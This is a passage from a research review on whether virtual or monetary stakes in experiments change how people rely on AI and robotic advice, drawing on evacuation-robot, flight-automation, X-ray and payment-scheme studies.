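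Heights also affect some people much more than others. About 28% of adults experience some distress at heights during their lives. In *The Effects of Virtual Height Exposure on Postural Control and Psychophysiological Stress*, a virtual platform at up to 40 metres raised the distress, heart rate and skin conductance of 42 participants, more so in those who feared heights. A €10 penalty is at least the same sum for everyone, but a virtual fall may terrify some participants and only amuse others, so researchers who use one need to measure how risky it felt to each person.

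A headset cannot reproduce the knowledge that a drop is real. Tersteeg and colleagues had people walk along a narrow walkway 3.5 metres up and sometimes replaced their view of the drop with surroundings like those at ground level. According to Huppert and colleagues, people still walked cautiously, because they knew the drop was there. Participants in ViRTRAS see a drop but know that there isn't one. Knowing whether the drop is real may matter more for a considered decision, such as whether to open another reading, than for a reflex or a racing heart. Bodily reactions that match those at real heights are therefore only indirect evidence that checking would match as well.

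None of these height studies gave people an aid to check. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Virtual Reality Check* compared people's trust in a mobile robot when they met it in a real museum exhibition, in a virtual copy of the exhibition and in an on-screen version. The setting had no significant effect on trust or engagement. But visitors to an exhibition have little to lose if a robot is wrong, so the finding is about how real the robot seemed, not how real any danger seemed. A direct test would give people the same imperfect aid on a virtual ramp and on a real one, with a harness and a safely low drop, and compare how often they checked it.

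## What makes participants treat a consequence as genuine?

People on the virtual ramp knew they could not fall, yet those with the full aid checked it more at 70 metres than at half a metre. Researchers have suggested several features that could make people respond to a loss they know isn't real, including a convincing setting, a believable emergency, a duty to justify one's decisions and harm to somebody else. In the simple model of checking, each would raise w, the weight a person gives to a loss. Few experiments vary one of these features while keeping the aid's accuracy and the size of the loss constant, which is necessary to isolate its effect.

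### The feeling of being there

In *Decision Making in Virtual Reality*, Domurat distinguishes immersion from presence. Immersion is how completely the equipment replaces a person's surroundings, so the researcher controls it. Presence is the person's sense of being in the scene, and better graphics do not guarantee it. In 2009 Slater, a virtual reality researcher, divided presence into place illusion, the feeling of being in the location, and plausibility, the feeling that events there are really happening.

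A headset could make participants in the student support task feel that they were in an office. But if the student across the desk ignored everything they said, they might not feel that the student was about to drop out. Domurat thinks plausibility, more than place illusion, determines whether people fully engage with their choices.

The economists Harrison, Haruvy and Rutström argue that immersive settings can bring out people's natural behaviour. This may be because such settings restore the cues people rely on outside the laboratory, so they can act from habit instead of working out what the researcher wants.

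Gambling tasks support this argument only in part. In the Iowa Gambling Task, people start with an imaginary loan of $2,000, draw 100 cards from four decks and must learn that two of the decks lose money in the long run. Oberdörfer and colleagues first found that people made worse choices with a headset than at a screen. In *Enchanted by Your Surrounding?* (2021), they repeated the comparison with the cards filling the same share of the player's view in every version. Neither using the headset nor moving the game from a virtual laboratory to a virtual forest made a significant difference. The earlier result may have occurred because the cards looked bigger in the headset.

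A different version of the task did change people's choices. Laycock and colleagues (2024) replaced the decks with doors in a virtual building, and each choice moved the participant closer to or further from danger. When the building was collapsing, people were slower to learn which doors were better and reacted more to short-term rewards. They were trying to escape the collapse, whereas the forest was only a backdrop. Domurat concludes that immersion matters when the space, the body, the emotion or the other people in a scene are part of the decision. By that reasoning, a headset would add little to a study of loan officers, who read applications on a screen anyway, and more to a study of pilots.

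The evidence from shopping is mixed. Domurat reports that in Fang and colleagues' yogurt experiment, the gap between hypothetical and binding choices was smallest in the virtual supermarket, but Fitzgerald's re-analysis did not clearly support this.

A high presence score is also hard to interpret. According to *Automated interaction may reduce emotional reactivity in VR* (Diemer, Sich and colleagues, 2025), presence and fear increase each other. If participants who feel more present also behave more realistically, fear may have caused both.

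An experiment by Diemer and colleagues suggests that minor details of a laboratory can affect how participants respond. Healthy volunteers saw virtual spiders, a virtual audience or both, and received instructions from either a live experimenter or a recording. The recording lowered their emotional arousal when they saw the spiders but not when they faced the audience. Among those who heard the recording, people felt more present if they wore a smartwatch that supposedly monitored their bodies but actually collected no data. No one made decisions with an aid, but the results are a reason for caution about online studies, which usually have neither a live experimenter nor a monitoring device.

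### An emergency on a screen

Participants know that researchers are not allowed to hurt them. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) tested whether a described emergency could still affect how people use an aid. In each of two rounds, online participants had to find their way out of a virtual, maze-like office. Before each round, they chose whether a robot should guide them. The robot either went straight to the exit, took a long detour or stopped somewhere with no exit in sight.

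In one experiment, 106 people could earn a $1 bonus per round, which began to shrink after 30 seconds and reached zero after 90. In the other, 129 people received flat pay and read on screen that there was an emergency, which they would survive only if they got out within 60 seconds. The table covers 90 people in each experiment who used the robot in the first round.

| Second round | Bonus | Described emergency |
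|---|---|---|
| Used the robot again after good guidance | 83% | 97% |
| Used the robot again after bad guidance | 70% | 50% |
| Reported trust after good guidance | 80% | 90% |
| Reported trust after bad guidance | 40% | 37% |

Bad guidance reduced stated trust about equally in both experiments, but it reduced later use by 13 percentage points when people were playing for money, compared with 47 points in the emergency. By the published figures, the difference between these effects is 33 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11 to 56. Trust and use were also more closely related in the second round of the emergency (φ = .75, where 1 is a perfect match) than in the second round played for money (φ = .42).

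An imaginary danger therefore brought behaviour closer to stated trust than a small amount of real money did. This fits the idea from the alarm experiments that people act on their trust more when they have something to lose, and suggests the loss can be virtual. People were also warier of the robot in the emergency from the start. In the first round, 70% chose it, compared with 85% in the bonus version, and many said they did not want to put their lives in the hands of a machine.

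However, the researchers tested the monetary bonus and the emergency in separate experiments, without randomly assigning people between them, and the experiments also differed in other ways. The emergency robot had arms and a sign identifying it as an evacuation robot, and the instructions asked people to act as they would in a real emergency. The robot that took a detour needed about 90 seconds, so people who stayed with it in the emergency ran out of time, which made its failure harder to miss than in the bonus version, where they still reached the exit. Six people who used a bad robot again in the bonus version said they had not realised that it performed badly, compared with two in the emergency.

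Participants' comments show that some took the emergency more seriously than others. One wrote "Burning building, needed to get out", while others compared the task to chasing a high score in a video game. At least 13 of the roughly 30 people who went back to a bad robot in the emergency gave curiosity as a reason, which would probably be an unusual motive in a real fire.

### Smoke in a real building

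For *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li and colleagues staged an emergency in a real building. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each volunteer to a conference room to complete a survey and read a magazine article. The volunteers did not know the study's true purpose. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot directed them to an exit at the back of the building rather than to the marked doorway they had entered through.

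All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including 13 whom it had just led into the wrong room or round in circles. The researchers then tested more obvious failures on 16 other people. For some, the robot appeared to break down before the emergency, and for others it pointed towards a dark room blocked by furniture. Bioscience Technology's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016) quotes Robinette's count for all 42 volunteers: 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit.

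In the online emergency, half of the people who had seen the robot fail refused to use it again, while in the building none of the 13 refused. This gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it has several other possible explanations. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that feeling actual danger may make people more likely to trust a faulty robot. Georgia Tech's account suggests that people under time pressure may have treated the robot as an authority figure.

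The robot's earlier mistakes also had more serious consequences online, where bad guidance made people fail to escape or lose their bonus. In the building, it only made participants a little late for a survey, so they had less reason to lose trust in the robot.

A credibility rating casts doubt on the explanation based on danger. This study used real smoke in a real hallway, yet Vereschak and colleagues report that participants rated the evacuation 1.5 out of 7. They cite it as an example of an unconvincing simulation in their discussion of virtual outcomes such as simulated car accidents. Wagner, one of the researchers, also lists low scores for realism, along with a noticeable change in confusion, in the slides *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*.

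If the volunteers did not believe the fire was real, they would have seen no risk in following the robot and may have been going along with the experiment. Their behaviour would then show what people do when little is at stake. But they gave their ratings after leaving the building, when they could see that nothing had burned. Someone might take an alarm seriously for half a minute and later call it unconvincing. Wagner also notes that few people noticed the exit sign and most focused on the robot, so some may not have realised they had a choice.

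The experiment had no group in which the robot led people to the back exit when there was no smoke, so it could not measure how much the apparent emergency contributed to their decision to follow. The study shows that people followed an unreliable robot in a real building, but not that they did so because they felt in danger.

The team found a difference between virtual and physical settings in only some of its measurements. When people only had to interpret a robot's gestures and signs, and had nothing to lose by misunderstanding them, the results were consistent across a virtual robot, a video of a physical one and a robot in the same room.

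### Making an emergency more convincing

In *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021), Wagner explains why staged emergencies are difficult. People must believe they may be in danger for their fight-or-flight responses to begin, but a participant who panics could get hurt. On a university campus, word that the fire is fake can also spread quickly, so researchers have to finish within a few days and nights. Wagner reports "mixed results" from physical experiments meant to confirm the team's simulation findings.

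One approach is to surprise participants with an emergency during a dull task. In *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (2023), people expected to read a paper and answer questions about it, and smoke alarms sounded four minutes after they sat down. Another approach combines surprise with virtual reality. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) describes a simulation that starts in a virtual copy of the room where the participant is sitting. A robot then gives an uneventful tour of a second building, so that people stop expecting an emergency before the fire begins.

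*Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, uses a similar sequence that ends with a gunman attacking a virtual university building. People in the smoke experiment may have followed the robot because they thought the study required it. To address this, the robot in the virtual building tells participants that they may go anywhere, gives them two minutes to explore and later points out that they can leave by any exit. A comparison group faces the attack after its robot has switched itself off, which shows what people do without advice.

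Holbrook and colleagues report, without giving figures, that participants take the attack seriously and behave as people did in earlier staged emergencies. They also plan to add a suit that delivers electrical stimulation, so that a simulated injury causes real pain. The stakes in a study with the suit would no longer be purely virtual.

Immersion does not guarantee that people will rely on an aid. In *Red or Blue Door* (2024), a study from the University of Twente, 75 people searched a virtual reality maze with an autonomous drone and could follow or ignore its advice in each room. The researchers wanted to compare the effects of a drone misleading people by mistake and misleading them because it had other priorities. So few people followed the advice that the researchers could not carry out the planned analyses. Compliance rates alone cannot show whether people ignored the drone because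 they distrusted it, because they wanted to explore or because a wrong door did not matter to them.

### Having to justify a decision

Experimenters can create accountability more easily than danger. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) gave people a simulated flight task with an automated aid and made some of them accountable for their performance. People who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors caused by depending on the aid, such as missing problems it did not report and following its instructions when better information contradicted them.

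This is some of the best evidence for any of these features, because the researchers varied accountability directly and measured errors as well as attitudes. But it does not show that accountability makes a virtual crash feel more real. Having to explain oneself to another person is a small real consequence, since any embarrassment outlasts the task. Participants may have checked the aid mainly to have a good answer ready. That may be enough for a researcher who wants to imitate a workplace.

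The effect may be weaker in people who already feel responsible. In an earlier simulator study, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) found that telling professional pilots they were accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of what they had been told, were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only in a later analysis, and more careful pilots may be more likely to say they feel accountable.

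Natarajan and Gombolay (2020) included accountability in a study of robots that advised people during a timed game. The robot's behaviour and how human it seemed were the most important predictors of trust and compliance. Accountability could even increase overreliance in workplaces where staff have to explain each decision that departs from the aid's advice, because following the advice becomes the easiest choice to defend.

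### Harm to somebody else

When a radiologist misses a tumour, the patient suffers, so an experiment on radiologists should put someone else at risk.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) used simulated drone strikes. In the first experiment, 135 people decided whether a target was an enemy or an ally and rated their confidence. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and the participants decided again and chose whether to fire a missile. When the robot disagreed, people reversed their decision in most cases, even though it had told them it could be wrong.

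No one died in this experiment, though the results look like severe overreliance with lives at stake. No comparison group identified the same targets without a missile, so the experiment cannot show whether the imagined deaths made people more or less careful. Freel and colleagues varied the seriousness of an imaginary mistake but measured only trust ratings.

Researchers who study moral dilemmas compare people's detached judgements with their actions. In a common dilemma, people must decide whether to harm one person to save several. Domurat describes an experiment by Francis and colleagues (2017) in which people chose to sacrifice the one person more often when they had to act in a virtual scene than when they judged the case from outside.

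Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, used victims that participants believed to be real. People could let five mice receive a painful electric shock or press a button to shock one other mouse instead. In fact, no mouse received a shock. People were about twice as likely to leave the button alone when the choice was hypothetical as when they thought it was real.

In both experiments, acting made people more willing to harm one to save several. This suggests that a virtual victim may shift choices in the same direction as a real one, but the tasks differed too much to compare the sizes of the shifts. Neither experiment involved advice from a machine.

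Researchers could test this more closely with payments to charity, giving everyone the same imperfect aid and varying only the result of an error. Each error would reduce a real donation for some participants, reduce an imaginary one for others, and have no consequence for the rest. The real donation might not have the greatest effect, since losing ten cents for a charity may trouble people less than watching an invented patient get worse.

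### Seeing the loss happen

A consequence might feel more genuine if people experience it instead of reading about it. In Robinette and colleagues' online emergency, people who failed to escape in the first round typically said they were upset, and almost all of them vowed to survive the second. But the failure also taught many of them that the robot was unreliable. Either the loss or what they learned about the robot could make them more careful the next time, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the loss itself mattered.

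Domurat cites research by Hertwig and colleagues (2004), who found that people give too much weight to a rare event when they read its probability and too little when they learn it from experience. An aid's errors are often rare. If an aid is wrong 5% of the time and each participant sees 20 cases, about 36% of participants will never see an error (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36), and they may stop checking however serious the consequences would be. So feedback can make a loss more vivid but also make it seem less likely.

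Researchers could separate these effects by telling all participants when the aid was wrong but showing only some of them what happened as a result. In the support office task, everyone would learn that a prediction had been wrong, and half would also see the student leave without a degree.

The timing of feedback also affects how realistic a study is. Of the 65 quantitative studies that Vereschak and colleagues examined, 39 gave feedback immediately, and only one waited a day and one waited weeks. A lender may not learn for years whether a loan was a mistake, so immediate feedback could make participants more attentive to consequences than people are in such jobs.

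### Tasks that resemble one's own work

Professionals may find a simulated consequence meaningful because they know what it would mean at work. A nurse, for example, understands why a wrong dose matters without being given a story. Professionals also have checking habits that students lack. These habits could make them look careful in an experiment even if they did not feel that anything was at stake.

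Familiarity can also make a simulation less convincing, perhaps because people who know the real setting well notice what is missing. In 1984 Anderson and Brown had experienced gamblers play blackjack in a real casino and in an artificial one. Domurat reports that the players' heart rates were higher in the real casino, even though the game was formally the same.

Researchers could separate the effect of professional meaning from that of skill by giving the same professionals two equally difficult tasks, one from their own field and one from another, with equally accurate aids. Comparing professionals with students would not separate the two effects, because professionals are also better at recognising wrong advice.

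| Feature | Tested with a decision aid? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Immersive setting | Mostly borrowed from gambling and shopping research | Little effect when the setting is only a backdrop |
| Virtual danger to the participant's body | Yes | More checking at a greater virtual height, among people with the full aid |
| Described emergency | Yes, with a robot guide | Use fell more after bad guidance, but the comparison was between separate experiments |
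| Real smoke and alarms | Yes, with a robot guide | Nearly everyone followed, but there was no group without smoke and credibility was low |
| Live experimenter or monitoring device | No, borrowed from research on fear | Effects on arousal or presence in some conditions |
| Having to justify decisions | Yes | Fewer errors in one experiment, no significant effect on professional pilots |
| Virtual harm to others | Yes | Lower trust after a serious imaginary error; effect on reliance unknown |
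| Real harm to others | No, borrowed from research on moral choice | Choices differed from hypothetical ones |
| Seeing the loss happen | Yes, but not separately from learning about the aid | People were upset by failure and became warier of the robot |
| Professional meaning | Not separately from skill | Pilots who felt accountable checked more |

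## Does paying for correct answers change how people use AI advice?

Money is the easiest real outcome to add to an experiment. In tasks without an adviser, pay usually makes people work harder but does not always improve their answers. Advice complicates this, because a participant who wants to be right can think harder about their own answer, check the advice more closely, or follow it more often.

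To see which of these happens, researchers must give the same advice to people with and without money at stake. Few have done so. *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (2024), for example, describes bonuses that ranged from nothing to 20 pence per percentage point of performance, but the researchers varied them only among people who worked without an algorithm's recommendations.

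### Flat pay and performance pay

Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues (2026) compared different ways of paying participants in *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, published in *Management Science*. Their 1,489 participants estimated the nightly price of ten Airbnb apartments in Vienna from a photo, a description, review scores and a map. About a third worked alone. The rest gave a first estimate, saw an algorithm's estimate and then gave a final one. Some participants received flat pay, some earned more for more accurate estimates, and some competed in a tournament.

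The researchers measured reliance by the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the algorithm's. Someone who first says €60, sees advice of €100 and settles on €80 has moved halfway, so the weight is 50%.

Performance pay and tournament pay both increased reliance and effort compared with flat pay. The table shows these differences for people who received ordinary algorithmic advice, about 170 under each pay scheme.

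| Difference from flat pay | Performance pay | Tournament pay |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice, first apartment | +14 points | +5 points (not significant) |
| Weight of advice, apartments 2 to 5 | +9 points | +6 points |
| Weight of advice, apartments 6 to 10 | +9 points | +7 points |
| Time per apartment | +7.3 seconds | +6.0 seconds |
| Part of that time spent on the first estimate | 6.4 seconds | 5.6 seconds |

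People with money at stake spent almost all the extra time on their first estimate of the price, before they saw the algorithm's advice. Neither kind of pay made that first estimate significantly more accurate in these groups, yet people with money at stake changed it more after seeing the algorithm's estimate. Perhaps working longer made them realize how unsure they were.

Relying more on the algorithm made sense because it was good at the task. Having advice reduced the average error at least four times as much as either pay scheme did. But the extra reliance mostly did not significantly reduce the final error. The researchers suspected that differences between individuals were hiding a benefit, so they recalculated the final estimates as if everyone had weighted the advice as much as their group did on average. In this recalculation, performance pay significantly reduced the error, but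 tournament pay still did not.

*Incentives, Framing, and Trust in AI*, an earlier abstract by the same team, reports that pay improved performance with and without advice, while a later abstract mentions only effort and reliance. The earlier abstract also contrasts its findings with those of Arkes and colleagues (1986) and Ashton (1990), who found that financial incentives could undermine the benefits of an algorithm by encouraging people to put unproductive effort into their own judgement. Part of the difference may be that everyone in the apartment task had to give their own estimate before seeing the advice, so extra effort could not replace reading it.

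Attitudes changed less than behaviour. People on flat pay rated the algorithm's credibility at about 6 on a scale from 0 to 10, and neither kind of pay changed this significantly.

The researchers told some participants that the advice also drew on five people who knew the Viennese property market. With flat pay, this description raised the weight of advice by 9 points on the first apartment and by about 5 on the last five. With performance pay, it made almost no difference. Researchers could therefore conclude that people prefer advice with a human contribution or that they hardly care, depending on how they paid participants. This is the danger Fitzgerald describes, that the stakes alter a treatment's effect. But pay significantly altered the description's effect only for the first apartment. This change also disappeared when the researchers allowed for final estimates that overshot the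 advice or moved away from it.

The people on flat pay did not lose points or face any other virtual penalty. The experiment therefore shows that real money changes reliance compared with no stakes, but not whether a virtual loss could have had the same effect.

### Paying people who receive wrong advice

In the apartment task, relying more on the advice was usually a good idea. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro tested the opposite case in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. They asked six questions that their language model almost always got wrong, about small details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. Participants could always decline to answer.

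In three of the experiments, some participants had no money at stake. Others gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost if they declined. The table covers the participants who had access to the model's advice.

| Experiment | Requests for advice, out of 6 (unpaid → paid) | Correct answers (unpaid → paid) | Declined to answer (unpaid → paid) |
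|---|---|---|---|
| Payment rule shown once | 5.4 → 4.9 | 10% → 17% | 1% → 2% |
| Payment rule shown with every question | 5.3 → 4.5 | 11% → 16% | 2% → 8% |
| As above, but advice appeared automatically | Not applicable | 7% → 14% | 1% → 7% |

Here, paying for correct answers reduced reliance on the AI and improved accuracy. When participants saw the payment rule with every question, payment narrowed the accuracy gap between people with and without the advice by about a third. It also made people with the advice more willing to admit that they did not know. They still did so far less often than people without the advice, who admitted it about 40% of the time when paid.

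Paid participants may have looked up answers elsewhere; the researchers did not record whether they did. If that were the whole explanation, pay should also have helped people who had no AI advice. It did in the experiment where participants saw the payment rule once (accuracy rose from 28% to 33%), but not in the other two.

Participants' remaining reliance on the AI lost them money. With these payoffs, an answer is worth giving only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. In the experiment that showed the rule once, paid participants with AI access were right 17% of the time, declined 2% of the time and were wrong 81% of the time. That works out to an average loss of about 6 cents per question, which they could have avoided by declining every time. But their average confidence was 74 out of 100, so answering probably looked profitable to them. In the simple model of checking, payment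 had raised the cost of an error, but people still greatly underestimated how likely one was.

Other experiments also suggest that pay reduces overreliance without eliminating it. Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* gave people reasoning problems and an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. In one experiment, half of the 450 participants received a 20-cent bonus and learned immediately whether each answer was right, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. This changed performance, but faulty advice still lowered accuracy. Because the same participants received both the bonus and the feedback, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

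Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024) also offered incentives and found that people often followed AI advice that contradicted the available information or their own judgement. This harmed third parties as well as the people who took the advice.

### A larger bonus and a deadlier disease

In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2026) compared smaller stakes with larger ones. Participants examined X-rays of invented creatures made of eight blocks and decided whether each creature had a bone disease, a diagnosis that required at least two symptoms. They judged 40 X-rays without help, then judged the same 40 again, in a different order, with an AI system's diagnosis. The system was wrong about 12 of them. Johnson analysed the results of 52 people.

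| | Lower stakes | Higher stakes |
|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 24 | 28 |
| Promised bonus | £1.50 | £4.50 |
| Accuracy needed to keep the whole bonus | 75% | 90% |
| Accuracy at which nothing remained | 60% | 75% |
| Fictional disease | Mild, with low-risk treatment | Life-threatening, with invasive treatment and a warning on screen |

Participants learned only afterwards that everyone would receive £4.50. Those with higher stakes took longer over their decisions and followed wrong advice more often (r = .27, a small to medium effect), although Johnson had expected them to be more critical of the AI. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and the median trust rating was 3.38 in both.

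The money, the accuracy threshold and the story all changed together, so we can't tell which mattered. The threshold could have affected behaviour by itself. Someone who accepted every AI diagnosis would be right 70% of the time. If the bonus shrank evenly between the two limits, that person would keep £1 in the lower-stakes group and nothing in the higher-stakes group. People with the higher threshold therefore had more reason to look for the AI's mistakes, yet they followed more of them, and some may have done so because they decided that 90% was out of reach.

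It is also unclear whether the deadly disease felt more serious to participants. When Johnson asked how important the task was, the median answer in both groups was 5 out of 5, so most people could not have rated it higher. In *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (2022), researchers checked more directly by asking some participants whether the incentives had influenced their predictions.

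The evidence for increased overreliance is weak. Relative self-reliance, the share of cases in which people kept a correct first answer despite wrong advice, had a median of 33% with higher stakes and 42% with lower ones, a difference that was not quite significant (p = .054). Johnson reports a significant difference in decision time, but a difference of that size (0.44 standard deviations) would normally give a p-value of about .12 in groups this small.

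Johnson also concludes that under higher stakes, people deferred more to wrong advice the longer they deliberated. The published estimates support a weaker claim. With lower stakes, an increase of one standard deviation in decision time multiplied the odds of correctly keeping one's own answer by 3.09. With higher stakes, the corresponding figure was

3.09 × 0.32 ≈ 1

so taking longer neither helped nor hurt. Decision time was also something participants chose, and they may have spent longer on the cases they found hardest.

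People with higher stakes also accepted correct advice slightly more often, with a median of 67% against 61%, though this difference was far from significant. They may have relied on the AI a little more whether it was right or wrong, which would explain how overreliance could rise while accuracy stayed about the same.

### Gaining a bonus or losing money

Researchers can present the same payment as a gain or a loss. Suppose one group answers eight questions and earns 50 cents for each correct answer, while another starts with $4 and loses 50 cents for each error. Someone with five correct answers ends up with $2.50 either way, but people often feel more pressure when an error takes money away. A fair test of framing must keep final earnings equal for the same score.

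Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked 302 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. Each participant judged 24 reviews, with eight under each of these payment rules:

- **Bonus only:** 50 cents for each correct answer.
- **Bonus and deduction:** the same bonus, but a loss of 80 cents for each wrong answer.
- **Time limit:** the same bonus, but only for a correct answer within 30 seconds.

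Participants answered, saw the AI's advice and answered again. The advice was right for half of the reviews. About a third of participants saw no explanation, a third saw highlights on the words that had influenced the AI, and a third read an explanation written by ChatGPT.

Unlike most bonuses, the deduction could make people vulnerable. People working alone are right about 55% of the time on this task. At that rate, they would lose about 70 cents over eight reviews, whereas the bonus alone would earn them $2.20. But Haduong and Smith guaranteed everyone at least $20 an hour, topping up their pay if necessary, which may have made the deduction less threatening for people who did badly.

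People responded to the deduction by spending 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice. This did not make their reliance more appropriate overall:

| Explanation | Accepting useful corrections, with the deduction | Keeping correct answers despite wrong advice, with the deduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | Little change | Fell by 6% |
| Highlighted words | Rose | No change |
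| Written by ChatGPT | Fell by 5% | Fell by 8% |

Haduong and Smith interpret the falls as a negative effect of payment pressure, but their regression models do not support this. The payment rule did not significantly predict either kind of reliance. It did predict accuracy, which the time limit reduced. Individual scores for self-reliance were also very noisy, because each person saw only four reviews with wrong advice under each rule, and only those they had first judged correctly counted. That probably left two or three reviews for most people.

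The small effects fit the simple model's prediction that stakes matter little when both errors are equally bad and people have no more information to look up. They are weak evidence about framing, because the deduction also changed the amount at stake. A right answer was worth 50 cents more than a wrong one under the bonus rule and $1.30 more with the deduction. The effects also don't show whether money matters at all, since people could earn money for correct answers under every rule.

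Trust in the AI adviser predicted both kinds of reliance. This is consistent with the idea that people act on their trust when they have something to lose, but the experiment had no unpaid group, so it can't test that idea.

A registered trial varies the size of the loss more cleanly. Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky (2026), in *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives*, planned to have 400 people count objects in images, paying them 25 cents for each correct answer and deducting 12.5, 25 or 37.5 cents for each error. The AI is right two-thirds of the time, so following it earns money on average under all three penalties. Participants press one button to see the advice and another to use it, so the researchers can measure interest in the advice separately from acceptance of it. The registration does not yet include results.

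### Paying people to decide for themselves

Most payment schemes reward a correct answer whether the person worked it out or copied it from the AI. Holstein and colleagues modelled how the effort of thinking can lead to overreliance, and also tested a bonus for solving a problem independently. They gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, participants could accept the AI's answer or choose their own. The maximum performance payment was £1.80 in all three groups.

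| Payment for a correct answer | Accepted the AI's answer without trying | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 6p from either source | 51% | 64.3% |
| 3p, plus 3p for solving it independently | 13% | 63.2% |
| 3p, plus 6p for solving it independently when the AI was unsure | 20% | 65.3% |

Both bonuses greatly reduced reliance on the AI, but some of this independence was only apparent. When the bonus applied to every image, participants often chose to solve the problem themselves and then gave the AI's answer anyway, at a rate of 45% compared with 17% in the group without a bonus. One participant admitted doing this to collect the extra money even when the AI seemed right. Counting only clicks on the "accept" button would have made this behaviour look like healthy scepticism.

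Holstein and colleagues conclude that the bonus for every image harmed accuracy and the targeted bonus improved it. Each difference is about one percentage point, or a tenth of a standard deviation. A conventional comparison of two groups of 60 people would give a *t* value of about 0.5 for an effect that small, far from significance, but they report values of about 5 and 6. The drop in reliance was around one and a half standard deviations, which would be clear in either analysis.

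The experiment shows that money can change how much people rely on AI advice without clearly changing the quality of their decisions. The term "real stakes" is also less precise than it sounds, since all three groups had real money at stake and behaved very differently.

### Payment as a moderator

Paying people for correct answers might reduce algorithm aversion, their reluctance to use an algorithm even when it performs better than they do. It should do so if people avoid algorithms partly because they lose nothing by being wrong. Consistent with this, Greiner and colleagues found that people relied more on a good algorithm when they were paid for accuracy.

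A meta-analysis could compare paid experiments with unpaid ones to look for the same pattern. But sorting studies only by whether they paid participants could hide the effects of payment, as the experiments above illustrate.

| Experiment | Difference in payment | Quality of the advice | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greiner and colleagues | Flat pay or pay for accuracy | Much better than no advice | Rose with pay |
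| Marcoccia and colleagues | Nothing or 10 cents per answer | Almost always wrong | Fell with pay |
| Johnson | £1.50 or £4.50, with other changes | Right 70% of the time | Rose when the advice was wrong |
| Haduong and Smith | Bonus with or without a deduction | Right half the time | Small, mixed changes |
| Holstein and colleagues | Bonus for any correct answer or for solving independently | Better than people on some images and worse on others | Fell sharply with a bonus for independence |

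Performance pay raised the weight of advice by about 9 points in the apartment task. In the film task, it reduced requests for advice by about 8 percentage points when participants saw the payment rule once and 12 points when they saw it with every question. If a meta-analysis averaged these results on a common scale, the effects could nearly cancel out, even though payment moved people towards better decisions in both tasks. To detect this, researchers would also need to record how good the advice was and exactly what participants were paid for.

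Results might differ between studies that pay for correct answers and studies that don't for reasons other than pay. Economists run many of the first kind, and they may also choose different tasks and participants from other researchers. An experiment that randomly assigns people to flat pay or performance pay avoids this problem.

### Why does more effort not reliably improve judgement?

The simplest explanation is that payment can make people spend more time and attention on tasks like these, but they often lack the knowledge to tell whether the advice is right. People judging the hotel reviews unaided do barely better than chance, and someone who has forgotten the colour of a cartoon turtle cannot work it out by concentrating. Greiner and colleagues' participants spent more time on their own estimates without making them more accurate.

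This explains why accuracy stays the same, but not why overreliance might rise. Both of Johnson's groups saw the same X-rays, so the difficulty of the task alone cannot explain a difference between them. Difficulty and higher stakes together could, if people who examine an ambiguous image for longer become less sure of themselves and turn to the AI for reassurance. Johnson suggests something similar.

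Stress is another possible cause. Haduong and Smith compare the effect of their time limit to choking under pressure. Participants with the limit used an average of 20 of their 30 seconds per review, and some said they had just gone along with the AI. This is reasonable evidence that a deadline can make people rush, but weaker evidence about money, because the deduction slowed people down and had no clear effect on their reliance.

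Holstein and colleagues did measure mental strain. The bonus for solving difficult images on their own increased participants' strain, which accounted for about a quarter of the drop in the number of images they completed. Yet these participants relied on the AI less than the group without the bonus, so strain does not necessarily make people rely on AI more, at least when they earn more by working without it.

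People might also follow the AI to share responsibility for a serious mistake, since they would have only themselves to blame if they overruled a correct diagnosis. Haduong and Smith cite a survey of managers by Gazit and colleagues (2023), in which the pressure of responsibility overrode logical reasoning and made reliance less appropriate. But the managers only described what they would do. Johnson offers shared responsibility as a possible explanation, but did not measure whether participants felt responsible for the invented patients.

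In Skitka and colleagues' flight task, by contrast, accountability reduced errors, which suggests that responsibility does not simply make people defer to a machine to avoid blame. One difference is that participants in the flight task had better information for catching the aid's mistakes, whereas Johnson's participants could only look again at the same X-ray. Higher stakes may therefore lead people to check advice when they have a useful way to do so, and to defer to it when they don't. Researchers could test this by giving some participants a second, reliable scan and varying only the size of the bonus.

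## Do findings from simulated tasks hold in real work?

Bonuses and virtual falls are still part of an experiment. Observing similar decisions in experiments and at work tests more directly whether experimental findings carry over. Researchers have done this mainly with radiologists and drivers. The comparison is difficult because work differs from an experiment in much more than its stakes.

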